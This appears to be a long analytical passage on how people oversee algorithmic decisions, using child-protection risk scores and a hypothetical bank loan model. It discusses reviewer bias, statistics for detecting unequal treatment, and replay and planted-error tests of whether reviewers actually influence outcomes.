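The score came mostly from the family's past contact with child protection. It left out the new allegation, because the state's servers did not hold the text of the calls. The social workers practised on examples that showed why this mattered. In one, a child with no history gets a low score, but state law requires an investigation because the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. In another, a child gets a high score because of a long history, but the agency should not investigate because what the caller describes does not legally count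 as abuse or neglect. The tool estimated that only 48 per cent of children with the highest score, 20, would be removed from home within two years.

When the teams had access to the score, children had fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. A combined measure of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just significant (p = 0.046), and hospital visits for injuries fell by 21 per cent. The teams did not investigate more cases overall, or investigate high-scoring children more often, but they chose better which cases to investigate.

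When the score was available, the teams wrote more in their meeting notes about family structure and about what had changed since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills think the score helped by saving the teams the work of piecing together a family's history, which let them focus more on the new allegation. The improvement was concentrated in complicated cases.

The trial varied whether teams saw the score, not what they knew about the family, so it shows directly that the score helped the social workers. To find out whether the social workers also improved on the score, Grimon and Mills had to estimate what would have happened if decisions had been based on the score alone. They conclude that the teams probably did better, both in protecting children and in treating groups equally.

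People do not always use context in this way. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman et al., 2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, also in Colorado. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on the past and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision.

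The caseworkers' criticism of the algorithm was fair, but a reviewer can say "it lacks context" about any score he dislikes. His objection is easier to test if he names the missing fact. The bank employee's manager can check a note that the applicant has a signed contract with the resort, but not a note that the model does not understand people like her.

An organisation might try to draw out this knowledge by reminding reviewers what information the system lacks. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues tested such reminders in an online experiment, reported in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2023). The reminders changed how participants combined the model's prediction with other information, but did not reliably improve their own predictions. The effect also depended on how much participants already knew about the subject.

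A reminder leaves the reviewer to work out which fact matters and how much it should change the result. In an involved interaction, a specific question helps the reviewer identify the fact, and the system calculates its effect on the result. For example, "Has anything changed since the last report on this family?" is easier to answer usefully than "Is there anything the score does not reflect?" Involved interaction may therefore have an advantage over a reminder, although neither the experiment nor the child protection studies compared the two.

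Allegheny County still uses its tool. The county's Department of Human Services describes the tool on its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, as a support for professional judgement and says it has advised other places that were considering one. In 2018, Oregon introduced a tool inspired by Allegheny's, but dropped it in 2022.

### What a question tells the reviewer

A system that produces only a final score is a black box, because the reviewer sees only what goes in and what comes out. Chiodo and colleagues argue that every real query reveals a little of what happens inside, because it has to be in words a person can understand and it concerns something the system is about to use. With several queries, the reviewer sees a chain of smaller black boxes, joined at the points where he answers.

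If the bank's system shows the employee the question "Is the applicant's postcode relevant?", he learns before the decision that the model may be using postcodes. He can answer no and also tell his manager.

He cannot tell from the question whether the postcode is worth one point or twenty. The bank could show him the score each answer would give, for example 57 without the postcode and 49 with it. Because the bank lends at 50 or above, he would see that the postcode alone could decide the application. But when many questions remain, the system cannot show a single score for each answer, because the score also depends on his later answers.

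More seriously, the system may ask about one factor and then rely on a proxy for it. Suppose 80 per cent of applicants from a poor district pay their rent weekly, and 20 per cent of other applicants do, and the model deducts 10 points for weekly rent. The employee says that the postcode is irrelevant, and the system drops it. Applicants from the district still lose 8 points on average, and the others lose 2. The employee has answered correctly but now has good reason to believe, wrongly, that the district no longer affects the score.

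Something similar could happen in child protection. The model in the Colorado trial did not use race, ethnicity or disability. Most of its predictive power came from records of the family's past contact with child protection, and the agencies that create those records investigate Black children more often. If the system asked whether race was relevant, a social worker would say no, and the score would stay the same. A more useful question would be whether an earlier investigation that found nothing should count against the family.

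Chiodo and colleagues suggest that a reviewer could confirm or deny the relevance of factors such as religion, race or sex. That seems a poor question to ask a reviewer. If a bank may not refuse someone because of her religion, its employees should not be able to answer that religion is relevant, and the developers should remove the factor before the system handles any cases. Questions are more useful for factors that are legitimate in some cases and misleading in others, such as job changes.

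The reviewer also has to recognise an improper factor. AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025) describes an exercise in which experts played developers, reviewers and decision subjects in two real cases, one from health care and one from welfare. When the participants learned how the cases had turned out, they observed that both systems reflected biases the reviewers already held, so the reviewers were badly placed to notice anything wrong. For example, if the bank's employees have always thought of people from a certain district as bad payers, a question about the postcode will not surprise them.

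Finally, reviewers get questions only about factors that the system's designers thought of. The question about postcodes exists because somebody suspected that postcodes could be a problem. If nobody has considered a factor, it passes through one of the smaller black boxes and reviewers get no question about it.

### Differences that no single case shows

Even an attentive reviewer who answers every question well can miss unequal treatment. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally qualified, and the bank approves 70 per cent of the first group and 56 per cent of the second. The employee reviews five applications from each group every day, so on average he sees 3.5 approvals in the first group and 2.8 in the second.

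He would have to notice a difference of less than one approval a day, and if the applications are independent, the second group gets at least as many approvals as the first on 44 per cent of days. He could also easily see a difference in approval rates where there is none. If the bank approved 70 per cent of both groups, the first group would still get more approvals on 36 per cent of days by chance.

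Statisticians can calculate how many cases it takes to detect such a gap. They usually accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of finding one that exists. These choices give the factors 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula below, where 0.63 is the average of the two approval rates:

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.63 × 0.37) + 0.84 × √(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.56 × 0.44))² / (0.70 − 0.56)²

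This comes to 186 applicants in each group. At five a day, the employee would need 38 working days, or nearly eight weeks, and would have to record every result. If ten employees with the same workload pooled their records, the bank would have enough cases in four days. One employee's impression of whether the system is fair is therefore worth far less than a simple count across the whole bank.

Small groups are a problem even for large studies. Only 3.6 per cent of the children in the Colorado trial were recorded as Black, about 169 children in 17 months across the groups with and without the score. Grimon and Mills found that access to the score reduced investigations of Black children with low scores, but they advise caution because the group was so small. A single county or bank may have to collect data for years, or combine its data with those of others, before it can draw reliable conclusions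 about a minority.

Counting also requires deciding what to count. When Stapleton and colleagues switched to the county's new data, they could identify individual children more reliably and had a better record of which families already had an open case. In their first analysis, the share of children investigated rose by about 10 percentage points after the tool was introduced, but in the second it did not change noticeably.

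The bank needs to take particular care in deciding which applicants are "equally qualified". If it matches applicants using its own model's income figures, it will compare the seasonal worker with people who really do live on 800 euros a month. It refuses them too, so its treatment of seasonal workers will look fair. If employees keep correcting the income of seasonal workers and hardly anyone else's, the bank has a group to examine and a reason to distrust the model's income figures.

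Gaube and colleagues distinguish longer-term oversight, such as monitoring fairness between groups, from correcting individual outputs in real time. A bank that relies on involved interaction needs both. The employee can find out that this applicant has a winter contract, which no statistic will show, but is unlikely to notice if the bank refuses one group too often. The bank can detect that by counting refusals in each group.

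### Finding the questions worth asking

If a system prompts reviewers only about problems its designers anticipated, the designers need to hear from people who know what else can go wrong. One way to do this is a fundamental rights impact assessment, which *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes as a structured process for working out, before an organisation starts using a system, how the system may affect rights such as privacy, non-discrimination and due process. EU law requires these assessments for some systems.

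An assessment can easily end as a document that nobody reads again. It would be more useful if each risk that depends on individual circumstances led to a question in the system. For the bank, this might look as follows:

| Risk | Who could point it out | Question for the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal workers look unemployed between contracts | Applicants and local employers | Does she have a contract to return to? |
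| Parents on leave look badly paid | Applicants | Is her current pay temporary? |
| A refusal costs someone her job | Applicants | Does she need the car to get to work? |
| A former partner ran up debts in her name | Debt advisers | Did she take out this loan herself? |

For each question, the bank has to decide what the system will do with the answers; otherwise the question is not a real query. The bank also has to make sure that the employee can find the answer. He can look for a contract in the file, but only the applicant is likely to know about her former partner. The bank could let her answer that question herself and have the employee check any evidence she provides.

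People who have been through a process know which of its assumptions are wrong. In Allegheny County, parents and their lawyers asked whether the screening tool discriminated against people with disabilities. The ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* reports that a lawyer filed a complaint with the US Justice Department for a couple named Hackney, and filed or helped with complaints for two other families, involving mental health conditions and recovery from addiction. According to Fortune (2023), the department had been scrutinising the tool after such concerns. The lawyer said the department later opened a formal investigation, but the department declined to comment.

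The complaints suggest that a system could ask call workers whether a parent's mental health treatment is a reason for more concern or less. The tool's data include records of such treatment, but a record may show either that the parent is seriously ill or that she noticed a problem and got help. A call worker could tell which, at least when the caller has said enough about the family. The county, rather than a worker handling one case, should decide whether the tool uses these records at all.

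Families can only raise such points if they know about the score. Larimer County in Colorado tested a tool modelled on Allegheny's and planned to tell families their scores if it adopted the tool. "It's their life and their history," a county manager said, according to the radio station WHYY's article *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*. A parent who sees a score of 19 can ask what it is based on, and may be the only person who knows that one of the records belongs to someone else.

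Amsterdam consulted affected people while developing Smart Check, a model meant to select welfare applications for closer investigation. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of the project in 2025. The city had left nationality and postcode out of the model, but in tests on past cases, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers adjusted the training data to correct this. In a live trial in 2023, the model was instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and women, and the city abandoned it.

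The city found these differences by comparing groups, and an official who looked at one application at a time would probably have missed them. The city had also presented its plans to a council that represents welfare recipients, and members objected to using any algorithm to decide which applicants to investigate. An official reviewing an application could not have acted on that objection, because by then the city had already decided to use the model.

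## Why steering fails

An official in that position lacks the power to intervene. This is one of four conditions that a reviewer must meet to reduce the risks of a system, according to Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*:

- Understanding: he knows enough about the case, the system and the likely effects of stepping in.
- Self-control: he can decide on an action and carry it out, which also requires him to stay attentive.
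- Power to intervene: he can change the system or its effects in a way that matters.
- Fitting intentions: he wants to reduce the risks, and gives other people's interests suitable weight.

The bank employee meets all four conditions when he answers "a gap between seasons" and the system recalculates the seasonal worker's income. He would lack understanding if he saw only the score of 38, and he would lack self-control if he were too tired to read her file. He would lack power if the system ignored his answer, and he would lack fitting intentions if he cared only about the bank's losses. Sterz and colleagues treat the conditions as matters of degree and don't specify how much of each is enough, so the list is more useful for explaining why a review failed than for certifying that one will work.

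### Five places where a review can break down

Chiodo and colleagues sort failures by where they arise: in the machine, in the process and workflow, at the interface between human and machine, in the human, or in outside circumstances such as laws and workplace demands.

The categories come mainly from conversations with developers. Between 2020 and 2022, one of the researchers sat on the ethics board of a programme for AI start-ups, advised more than 25 of them, and held longer workshops with three other companies. The developers understood technical failures well but tended to group all other failures together. Several said that a problem "would be human error, and not a problem in our technology". The discussions covered quite different issues, such as lost encryption keys, the colour of warnings, and contractual liability, so the researchers divided "human error" into four categories,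 which they then compared with earlier research. The categories describe what can go wrong but don't indicate how often it happens.

The Notre-Dame fire of April 2019 involved failures in several of these places. The cathedral's alarm system detected the fire and sent the monitoring office a message that did not give its exact location. The employee on duty was alone and on his third day in the job. He had to phone a guard to check the attic, a six-minute trip, but the guard went to the attic of the sacristy next door by mistake. The employee then rang his manager instead of the fire brigade and could not reach him. French fire alarms never call the brigade automatically, because of the risk of false alarms. More than half an hour passed between the first alert and the call to the brigade. Better training or a more precise message might have prevented the mistakes that the employee and the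 guard could be blamed for.

This was an endpoint action, and Chiodo and colleagues expect such setups to be especially vulnerable to unclear screens and late requests, because everything depends on one judgement. In trivial monitoring, they expect the reviewer to get tired, trust the machine too much, or lack the courage to stop it. Involved interaction gives him more chances to catch a mistake but also makes the process more complicated. At the bank, this might look as follows:

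| Place | What could go wrong | Effect of asking more questions |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The system misreads a date and finds a gap that never existed | The employee may notice, but the system may also adapt to him in unintended ways |
| Process and workflow | Two employees each assume that the other has checked the contract | Roles become easier to confuse |
| Interface | "Regular income?" could mean every month or every year | Each question is another chance for a misunderstanding |
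| Human | The employee stops reading carefully after the sixth question | Tiredness and bias can build up |
| Outside circumstances | Head office wants fewer loans to seasonal workers | Much the same in every setup |

These expectations are based on reasoning and case studies. Experiments on reviewers have mostly tested simpler setups, but they do show several of the mechanisms.

### Seeing the machine's view first

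Wrong advice can mislead even a reviewer who does not accept it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases. For each case, participants read seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw an assessment from an invented AI system, which agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

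Half of the participants saw the AI's assessment first and confirmed or changed it, then gave their own judgement on a separate screen. The other half did the same two things in reverse order. In the case with the wrong advice, these proportions gave the right answer:

| Step | Saw the advice first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, with no advice on the screen | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Confirming or changing the advice | 34.2% | 43.2% |

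The first row compares people who had already seen the wrong advice with people who had not, and shows that seeing it did a lot of harm. The difference in the second row is not statistically significant. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the advice and 32 afterwards, so at least 17 abandoned a correct answer.

Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the machine's wrong assessment, while 67 chose "medium". Some of those 67 would have chosen "medium" anyway, but the wrong assessment seems to have moved many people partway towards it. An organisation that counted only how often reviewers accept wrong advice would miss this effect.

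A second experiment, with 260 people rating nine cases from 0 to 100, gave similar results. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who had not yet seen the advice gave an average rating of 18, and people who had seen it gave 28. But when both groups confirmed or changed the advice, only about 30 per cent of each correctly decided all three cases in which the advice was wrong.

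Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the person decide first, using the AI for a second opinion, and having someone else settle any disagreement. Hiding the advice at first may lead to worse judgments when the advice is good. In the first experiment, people who saw correct advice before judging did better than those who did not, but the second experiment found no significant difference.

An involved interaction could also protect the first judgement by having the employee say what the two months without wages mean before he sees a score. If the system then builds his answer into the calculation, a low score cannot change his mind about the facts. The question must not reveal the system's view either, so it should be "What do these two months mean?" rather than "Did she lose her job?", which suggests an answer.

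Other remedies have had mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a series of experiments in which non-experts did a simulated medical task, and a warning made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. But *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* found that explanations did not make up for wrong advice when people were selecting staff. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes another experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. A warning is easy to add and worth trying, but an employee who sees the same one on every file may soon stop reading it, much as users of coding agents came to approve dangerous commands.

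### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers may also follow advice more readily when it matches what they already believe about a group, which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) call selective adherence. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) reports that people in their experiments did not follow the algorithm by default, but were significantly more likely to follow negative advice about someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The effect was about as strong when the advice came from a human expert, so the stereotype seems to matter more than whether the advice comes from a machine.

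Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find this pattern when they tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, awareness can help, though nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Agudo and colleagues describe another experiment that did find selective adherence, in predictions about crime. Participants agreed more with the algorithm when it rated Black defendants as high-risk and white defendants as low-risk.

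Asking more questions does not remove this problem, because the employee can apply the same stereotype to each answer. If he thinks migrant workers are unreliable, he may accept that a migrant fruit picker's gap in income means a lost job, and look for a contract only when the applicant is local. Each answer might look reasonable by itself. The bank could find the pattern by comparing how often he looks for more evidence for each group. It could also require him to open the same documents for every applicant before he answers.

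### Correcting scores without noticing the bias

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach tested whether people notice when a hiring algorithm treats one group worse. They asked 260 people, mostly in Germany, to review applicants for two jobs. Each job had eight applicants, all men, with a photograph, a short description and a score out of 100. Participants could change the scores. For half the participants, the algorithm scored applicants with Turkish names about 10 points lower than equally qualified German applicants. The other half saw fair scores.

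Afterwards, the researchers asked directly whether the algorithm had favoured Germans. Only 54 of the 130 people who had seen the biased scores said yes. Of the 130 who had seen the fair scores, 15 also said yes, so some of the 54 may have been guessing. People with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were less likely to report the bias, although these feelings explained only about 5 per cent of the variation.

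Participants corrected some of the unfairness. With the biased scores, their changes closed about 6 points of the 10-point gap on average. With the fair scores, they moved the two groups less than 2 points in the same direction. But the paper's analysis found that people who made larger changes were no more likely to report a bias, although its summary suggests that they were. They may have raised a Turkish applicant's score because his experience deserved it, without seeing that the algorithm underrated Turkish applicants in general.

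A reviewer who corrects a score in this way helps the person being scored but does not tell anyone that the system needs repair, so the bank still has to compare corrections between groups. Most of the participants had never worked in human resources, and nearly half were students, so experienced recruiters may notice more. However, each participant saw equally qualified applicants side by side, which makes bias easier to spot than when an employee handles one loan application at a time.

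### Too much on the screen

Reviewers need information, but each extra item takes effort to read. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which pharmacists checked medicines with the help of an AI prototype. According to Chiodo and colleagues' summary, the pharmacists' mental load increased substantially when the AI's help was switched on, because the screen then showed more.

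An involved interaction could easily make information overload worse. By the fifth question, the employee's screen might show the applicant's file, four earlier answers, the effect of each on the score, and a note about the system's uncertainty. Showing only the documents that concern the current question, and keeping the rest one click away, would help. Sterz and colleagues also suggest letting reviewers slow the system down, or using a tool to select the outputs that need review.

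In one statistical method, the system proposes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If the set has only one answer, the system decides alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. In some tasks, people chose more accurately from this short list than from all the options.

The method has a weakness when it is used for decisions about rights, because the 95 per cent guarantee holds only on average over all cases. If seasonal workers make up one applicant in a hundred, the system could be wrong about every one of them and still meet its target. It might propose only "refuse" for each of them, and the employee would never see their files. The bank would have to check the guarantee separately for groups like this, or always send their applications to a person.

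### Pressure to agree

People seem to accept a system's output more often at work than in experiments. Catalonia uses a tool called RisCanvi to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, according to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite, although only 18 per cent of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first also covers inmates with lower ratings.

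Requiring reviewers to give reasons can make them more careful, but it can also discourage them from intervening. Sterz and colleagues point out that someone who has to write a report after every override may accept an output he knows to be wrong. The bank would create this problem if it required a written justification for lending to someone with a low score but none for refusing her. It could instead ask for an equally short explanation for either decision.

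Reviewers may also have conflicting duties. A recruiter who must both find the best candidates and prevent discrimination may be reluctant to invite someone the system rates lower, even if he suspects the rating is unfair. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found signs of this conflict when they ran the Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

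First, 528 people did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to pay back. Professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany then chose one person from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the people they chose performed well. One group of professionals had no AI. Another had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. A third had advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality.

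Most participants would have earned more by always following either AI. But even when the AI rated one person clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. But a reviewer who ignores much of a system's advice can still pass on its bias. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The fair AI did not reduce discrimination by nationality.

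In follow-up interviews, 13 participants distinguished their own biases from their employers', but showed no willingness to challenge their employers' guidelines. The group was small and made up of volunteers, but the finding suggests that an organisation's rules may matter more than a reviewer's personal commitment to fairness. Participants also wanted to know when they should override the AI and how their decisions had turned out. The bank could give its employees written examples of good overrides and tell them later which borrowers repaid.

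The design of the reviewer's job also matters. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops, recommends giving reviewers autonomy, a stimulating task and a chance to master it. This should help them stay attentive and care about the result. The paper acknowledges that good design may not stop someone with conflicting interests or bad intentions.

### The overall record

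In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to lose accuracy in decision-making tasks and did better in tasks that involved creating something. It outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

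The last finding supports asking reviewers about what they know better than the system. The employee is probably worse than the model at estimating how likely a typical applicant is to repay, but better at finding out whether the resort will rehire this applicant. The bank can use both strengths if he answers the second question and leaves the first to the model. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has since become better than people at many more tasks, so choosing the questions carefully is now more important.

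A human-AI team can also protect people even if it is less accurate than the AI alone. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to work: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and performing better together than either the human or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues tested the third. The seasonal worker mainly needs error detection. A reviewer who catches wrongful refusals would help her, even if he also makes a few bad loans that lower the bank's average accuracy.

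### Errors that add up

A reviewer who answers many questions has many chances to make a mistake. Suppose the system asks ten questions, the employee answers each correctly 95 per cent of the time, and his mistakes are independent of one another. The probability that all ten answers are right is:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

Two in five files would then contain at least one wrong answer. With three questions, about 86 per cent of files would be free of mistakes, and with twenty, about 36 per cent. To get ten answers right in 95 per cent of files, the employee would have to answer each question correctly 99.5 per cent of the time.

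This matters most when a single mistake can change the decision. The seasonal worker got her loan with 57 points, and a wrong answer about either her winter contract or her job changes would have brought her below 50. An applicant with 80 points could lose 20 to careless answers and still get a loan.

Mistakes in an office are also unlikely to be independent. A tired employee may get several answers wrong in one file and none in the next. In an extreme case, he could get every answer right in 19 files and every answer wrong in the twentieth. He would still be right 95 per cent of the time, but 95 per cent of files would be free of mistakes, instead of the 60 per cent expected if mistakes were independent. The average would not show how badly the twentieth applicant was served.

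Later questions can correct earlier mistakes if they overlap. If the employee answers "a lost job", the system might next ask whether the applicant has a contract to start work again. When he says that she has one, the system could point out that the two answers may not fit together and return to the first. Suppose checks like this catch 80 per cent of his mistakes, and he gets the answer right 95 per cent of the time when he reconsiders. Each answer is then right with this probability:

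0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988

The chance of ten right answers rises from 60 to 89 per cent. If he repeats half of his mistakes when he reconsiders, it rises only to 74 per cent.

These figures assume that a check never makes the employee give up a right answer. But in the experiment by Agudo and colleagues, 49 people first judged the wrong-advice case correctly, and at least 17 of them gave up that answer when they saw a different view. A check should therefore show the employee that two facts conflict without suggesting which one is wrong, and direct him to the document that can show which is right.

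The order of questions also affects whether the employee can correct a mistake. If "a lost job" leads only to questions about unemployment benefit, the employee may never see a question about the contract, and the mistake remains. Before calculating the score, the system could list all the facts it will use and let the employee reopen any of them. The applicant could check the same list. She knows why she had no wages, so she is less likely to repeat the employee's mistake.

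More checks mean more reading, so adding them everywhere would overload reviewers again. Checks are most useful for answers that strongly affect the result. In the simulated robot corrections, too, asking for one well-chosen correction worked better than asking for every uncertain one.

### Many answers, little influence

Chiodo and colleagues warn that people can mistake the amount of interaction for its quality. Suppose the bank's system gives an applicant 39 points and prompts the employee with ten questions, each worth at most one point. Even if he answers all of them in her favour, she gets at most 49 points and the bank refuses her. None of the ten questions is a real query, although a record would show a human taking part ten times.

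If she starts with 40 points, she can reach 50 only if every answer is in her favour, so just one of the 1,024 possible combinations of answers leads to a loan. As long as the employee keeps giving favourable answers, each question is formally a real query, but he has very little influence. The question about the two months without wages gave him much more influence, because one answer changed the seasonal worker's income figure from 800 to 1,700 euros a month.

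The hiring experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach contained an even clearer example. After participants adjusted the scores, a page told them that the computer was calculating the final selection. Three seconds later they saw two finalists, whom the researchers had chosen in advance, so the adjustments had no effect on the selection. Participants could also say that they were dissatisfied and which factor should count more, but this did not change the selection either.

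Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options" and give a broken stop button as an example. People faced with them may disengage. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the outcome than those who had one. Likewise, a bank employee who suspects that his answers make no difference may stop looking for the contract, and so answer poorly on the rare occasion when his answer matters.

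The system could wait until he has finished the file, to avoid influencing his later answers, and then show him what each answer changed, or that it changed nothing. If he regularly answers ten questions and sees no effect, he can tell the bank to remove some of them or give his answers more weight.

### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

Ben Green analysed 41 policy documents on governments' use of algorithms and raised a more fundamental objection in 2022. According to Sterz and colleagues, he argued that there is little evidence that people can oversee these systems reliably, and that requiring human oversight may mainly legitimise systems that are not good enough. A public authority could buy a system it would never allow to decide alone, add a reviewer, and treat the problem as solved.

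Organisations often introduce AI because they consider human judgement unreliable, yet they then rely on human judgement to catch the AI's mistakes.

Chiodo and colleagues saw something similar among the start-ups, whose developers often put too much hope in human oversight. They describe a security failure in Australia that shows how a system can make a reviewer's mistake more likely. In April 2025, two men brought guns into the Melbourne Cricket Ground. An AI scanner had flagged them for a further check, but nobody passed a metal detector over them. Early reports suggested human error, but the scanner may have flagged so many harmless visitors that the staff had stopped expecting to find anything.

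Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. People have caught automated systems' errors, as the child protection workers in Allegheny County did when scores were too low, and researchers are learning which designs help. This is a good reason to keep oversight, but it does not show that any particular reviewer is effective.

Another reply is to make organisations prove that their oversight works. The Parliament Magazine calls for the EU's AI Act to require such tests. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 expert seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues propose measuring how often reviewers detect and override wrong outputs, and improving the design in response. This reply accepts much of Green's argument, since he too wants evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do so. If a system fails the test, the organisation should be prepared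 not to use it.

A third reply is to give the reviewer an easier task. Green argues, as Agudo and colleagues note, that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. A well-designed involved interaction avoids the harder task by asking the employee about facts, such as the winter contract, instead of the score. This seems the most promising of the three replies, but experiments have not yet compared it with a single decision at the end in cases about credit, jobs or benefits.

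Involved interaction can also worsen the problem Green describes. If an applicant complains, a bank that shows her ten questions and ten answers will look more careful than one that shows her a signature, even if none of the answers could have changed the result.

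## Testing whether a reviewer has real influence

An inspector who doubts those ten answers can run a replay test by changing one of them in the applicant's case and running the system again. This shows whether an answer can change the result, but not whether the reviewer answers well. To check that, an organisation can run a seeded-error test, planting known errors among ordinary cases and counting how many the reviewer corrects. No algorithm can determine for every program whether a reviewer matters, but both tests work on particular systems and cases.

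### Replaying a case with a different answer

For the seasonal worker's application, a replay test would go like this:

1. The inspector restores the system as it was on the day, with the same model, rules and data.
2. She reruns the case with the employee's original answers. The score should again be 57. If it isn't, the log is incomplete or the system is partly random, and she has to find out which before going on.
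3. She changes the answer about winter work from yes to no and leaves everything else alone. The score falls to 45 and the bank refuses the loan.
4. She restores that answer and changes the one about job changes. The score is 48, which is also a refusal.

Either answer could have changed the decision, so the employee had real influence over it. The inspector should also write down beforehand which way she expects the score to move. If the score rises when the employee says the job changes should count against the applicant, the system is inverting the employee's answers.

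Changing one answer at a time can miss a real query. For example, an applicant with the same figures got 48 points when her reviewer answered yes to both questions. Changing the answer about winter work to no gives 36, still a refusal, so the question seems to make no difference. But if the reviewer had disregarded the job changes, the answer about winter work would have decided whether she got the loan. The inspector therefore has to try each answer with every combination of later answers, or with a sample of combinations if the exchange is long. Finding one combination in which the answer changes the decision proves influence, but a sample can miss such combinations.

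A system built on a language model may give different results even when nothing has changed. If an agent recommends a loan 60 per cent of the time whatever the employee tells it, two runs with different answers from the employee will still disagree 48 per cent of the time by chance. The inspector therefore needs many runs for each answer. If "a gap between seasons" leads to 41 recommendations to lend in 50 runs, and "a lost job" leads to 14 in 50, the difference is 54 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 38 to 70. The formal definition of a real query helps little here, because both outcomes remain possible after either answer, so the inspector has to compare how often each outcome occurs.

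An agent also has to run in a closed copy of its environment, so that it doesn't email the fruit farm again. The inspector can feed it the replies that the credit agency and others gave the first time. If the changed answer leads the agent to contact somebody new, she has to invent a reply, which will partly determine the result.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of decision logs, for example 10 per cent, that includes both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. If the bank handles 5,000 applications a year and 1 per cent come from seasonal workers, a random 10 per cent sample would contain only about five of theirs. The bank should therefore deliberately replay more cases from groups that its system may treat badly.

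An employee who answers "a lost job" for every gap would pass a replay test as easily as a careful employee, because his answers change the results and the test does not check whether they are true.

### Planting known errors

Airports already test X-ray screeners with planted threats. Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes, shows screeners realistic but fictional threats at unpredictable moments and gives them immediate feedback on whether they found each one.

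The bank could do the same with invented applicants:

| Planted fault | What the employee should do |
|---|---|
| The system uses three months of income for a seasonal worker | Find her contract and report a gap between seasons |
| The file contains another person's debt | Notice that the date of birth doesn't match and have the debt removed |
| The system deducts points because the applicant receives a disability benefit | Reject the deduction and report it |
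| Two files are identical except for the applicant's apparent ethnicity | Give the same answers for both |

Before the test, two people who are not taking it should agree that the employee could find each fault from the file, and agree how it should be corrected. The bank should add invented files without faults, because otherwise an employee who objected to everything would get a perfect score. It should record separately whether he noticed the fault, whether he corrected it, and whether the final decision was right. If he notices the wrong debt but has no way to remove it, the system has failed rather than the employee.

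Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a "forced error" mode for this purpose. In its example, a system for granting aid proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to spot this and enter the right amount. AESIA wants the mode limited to test environments, because a deliberate error in a live system could cause a real one. The EDPS checklist recommends planting anomalies regularly, as long as this doesn't harm anyone or worsen the reviewers' work. Putting invented applicants in the live queue would largely avoid the danger AESIA describes, provided the bank blocks any payment, letter or credit record that their files might trigger.

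The test should cover the whole process as well as the employee. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns companies that use AI agents in their own work, proposes such a measure for policymakers: the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, that neither automatic monitors nor people identify. At the bank, suppose the system asks a question about 80 per cent of the faulty files and the employee corrects 90 per cent of those. The bank then corrects 72 per cent of the faulty files and misses 28 per cent, although a test of the employee alone would put the miss rate at 10 per cent.

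Even a perfect result leaves a good deal of doubt. Suppose the employees correct all 60 planted errors. If their true miss rate is p and the errors are independent, the probability of this is (1 − p)^60. The 95 per cent upper bound is the miss rate at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

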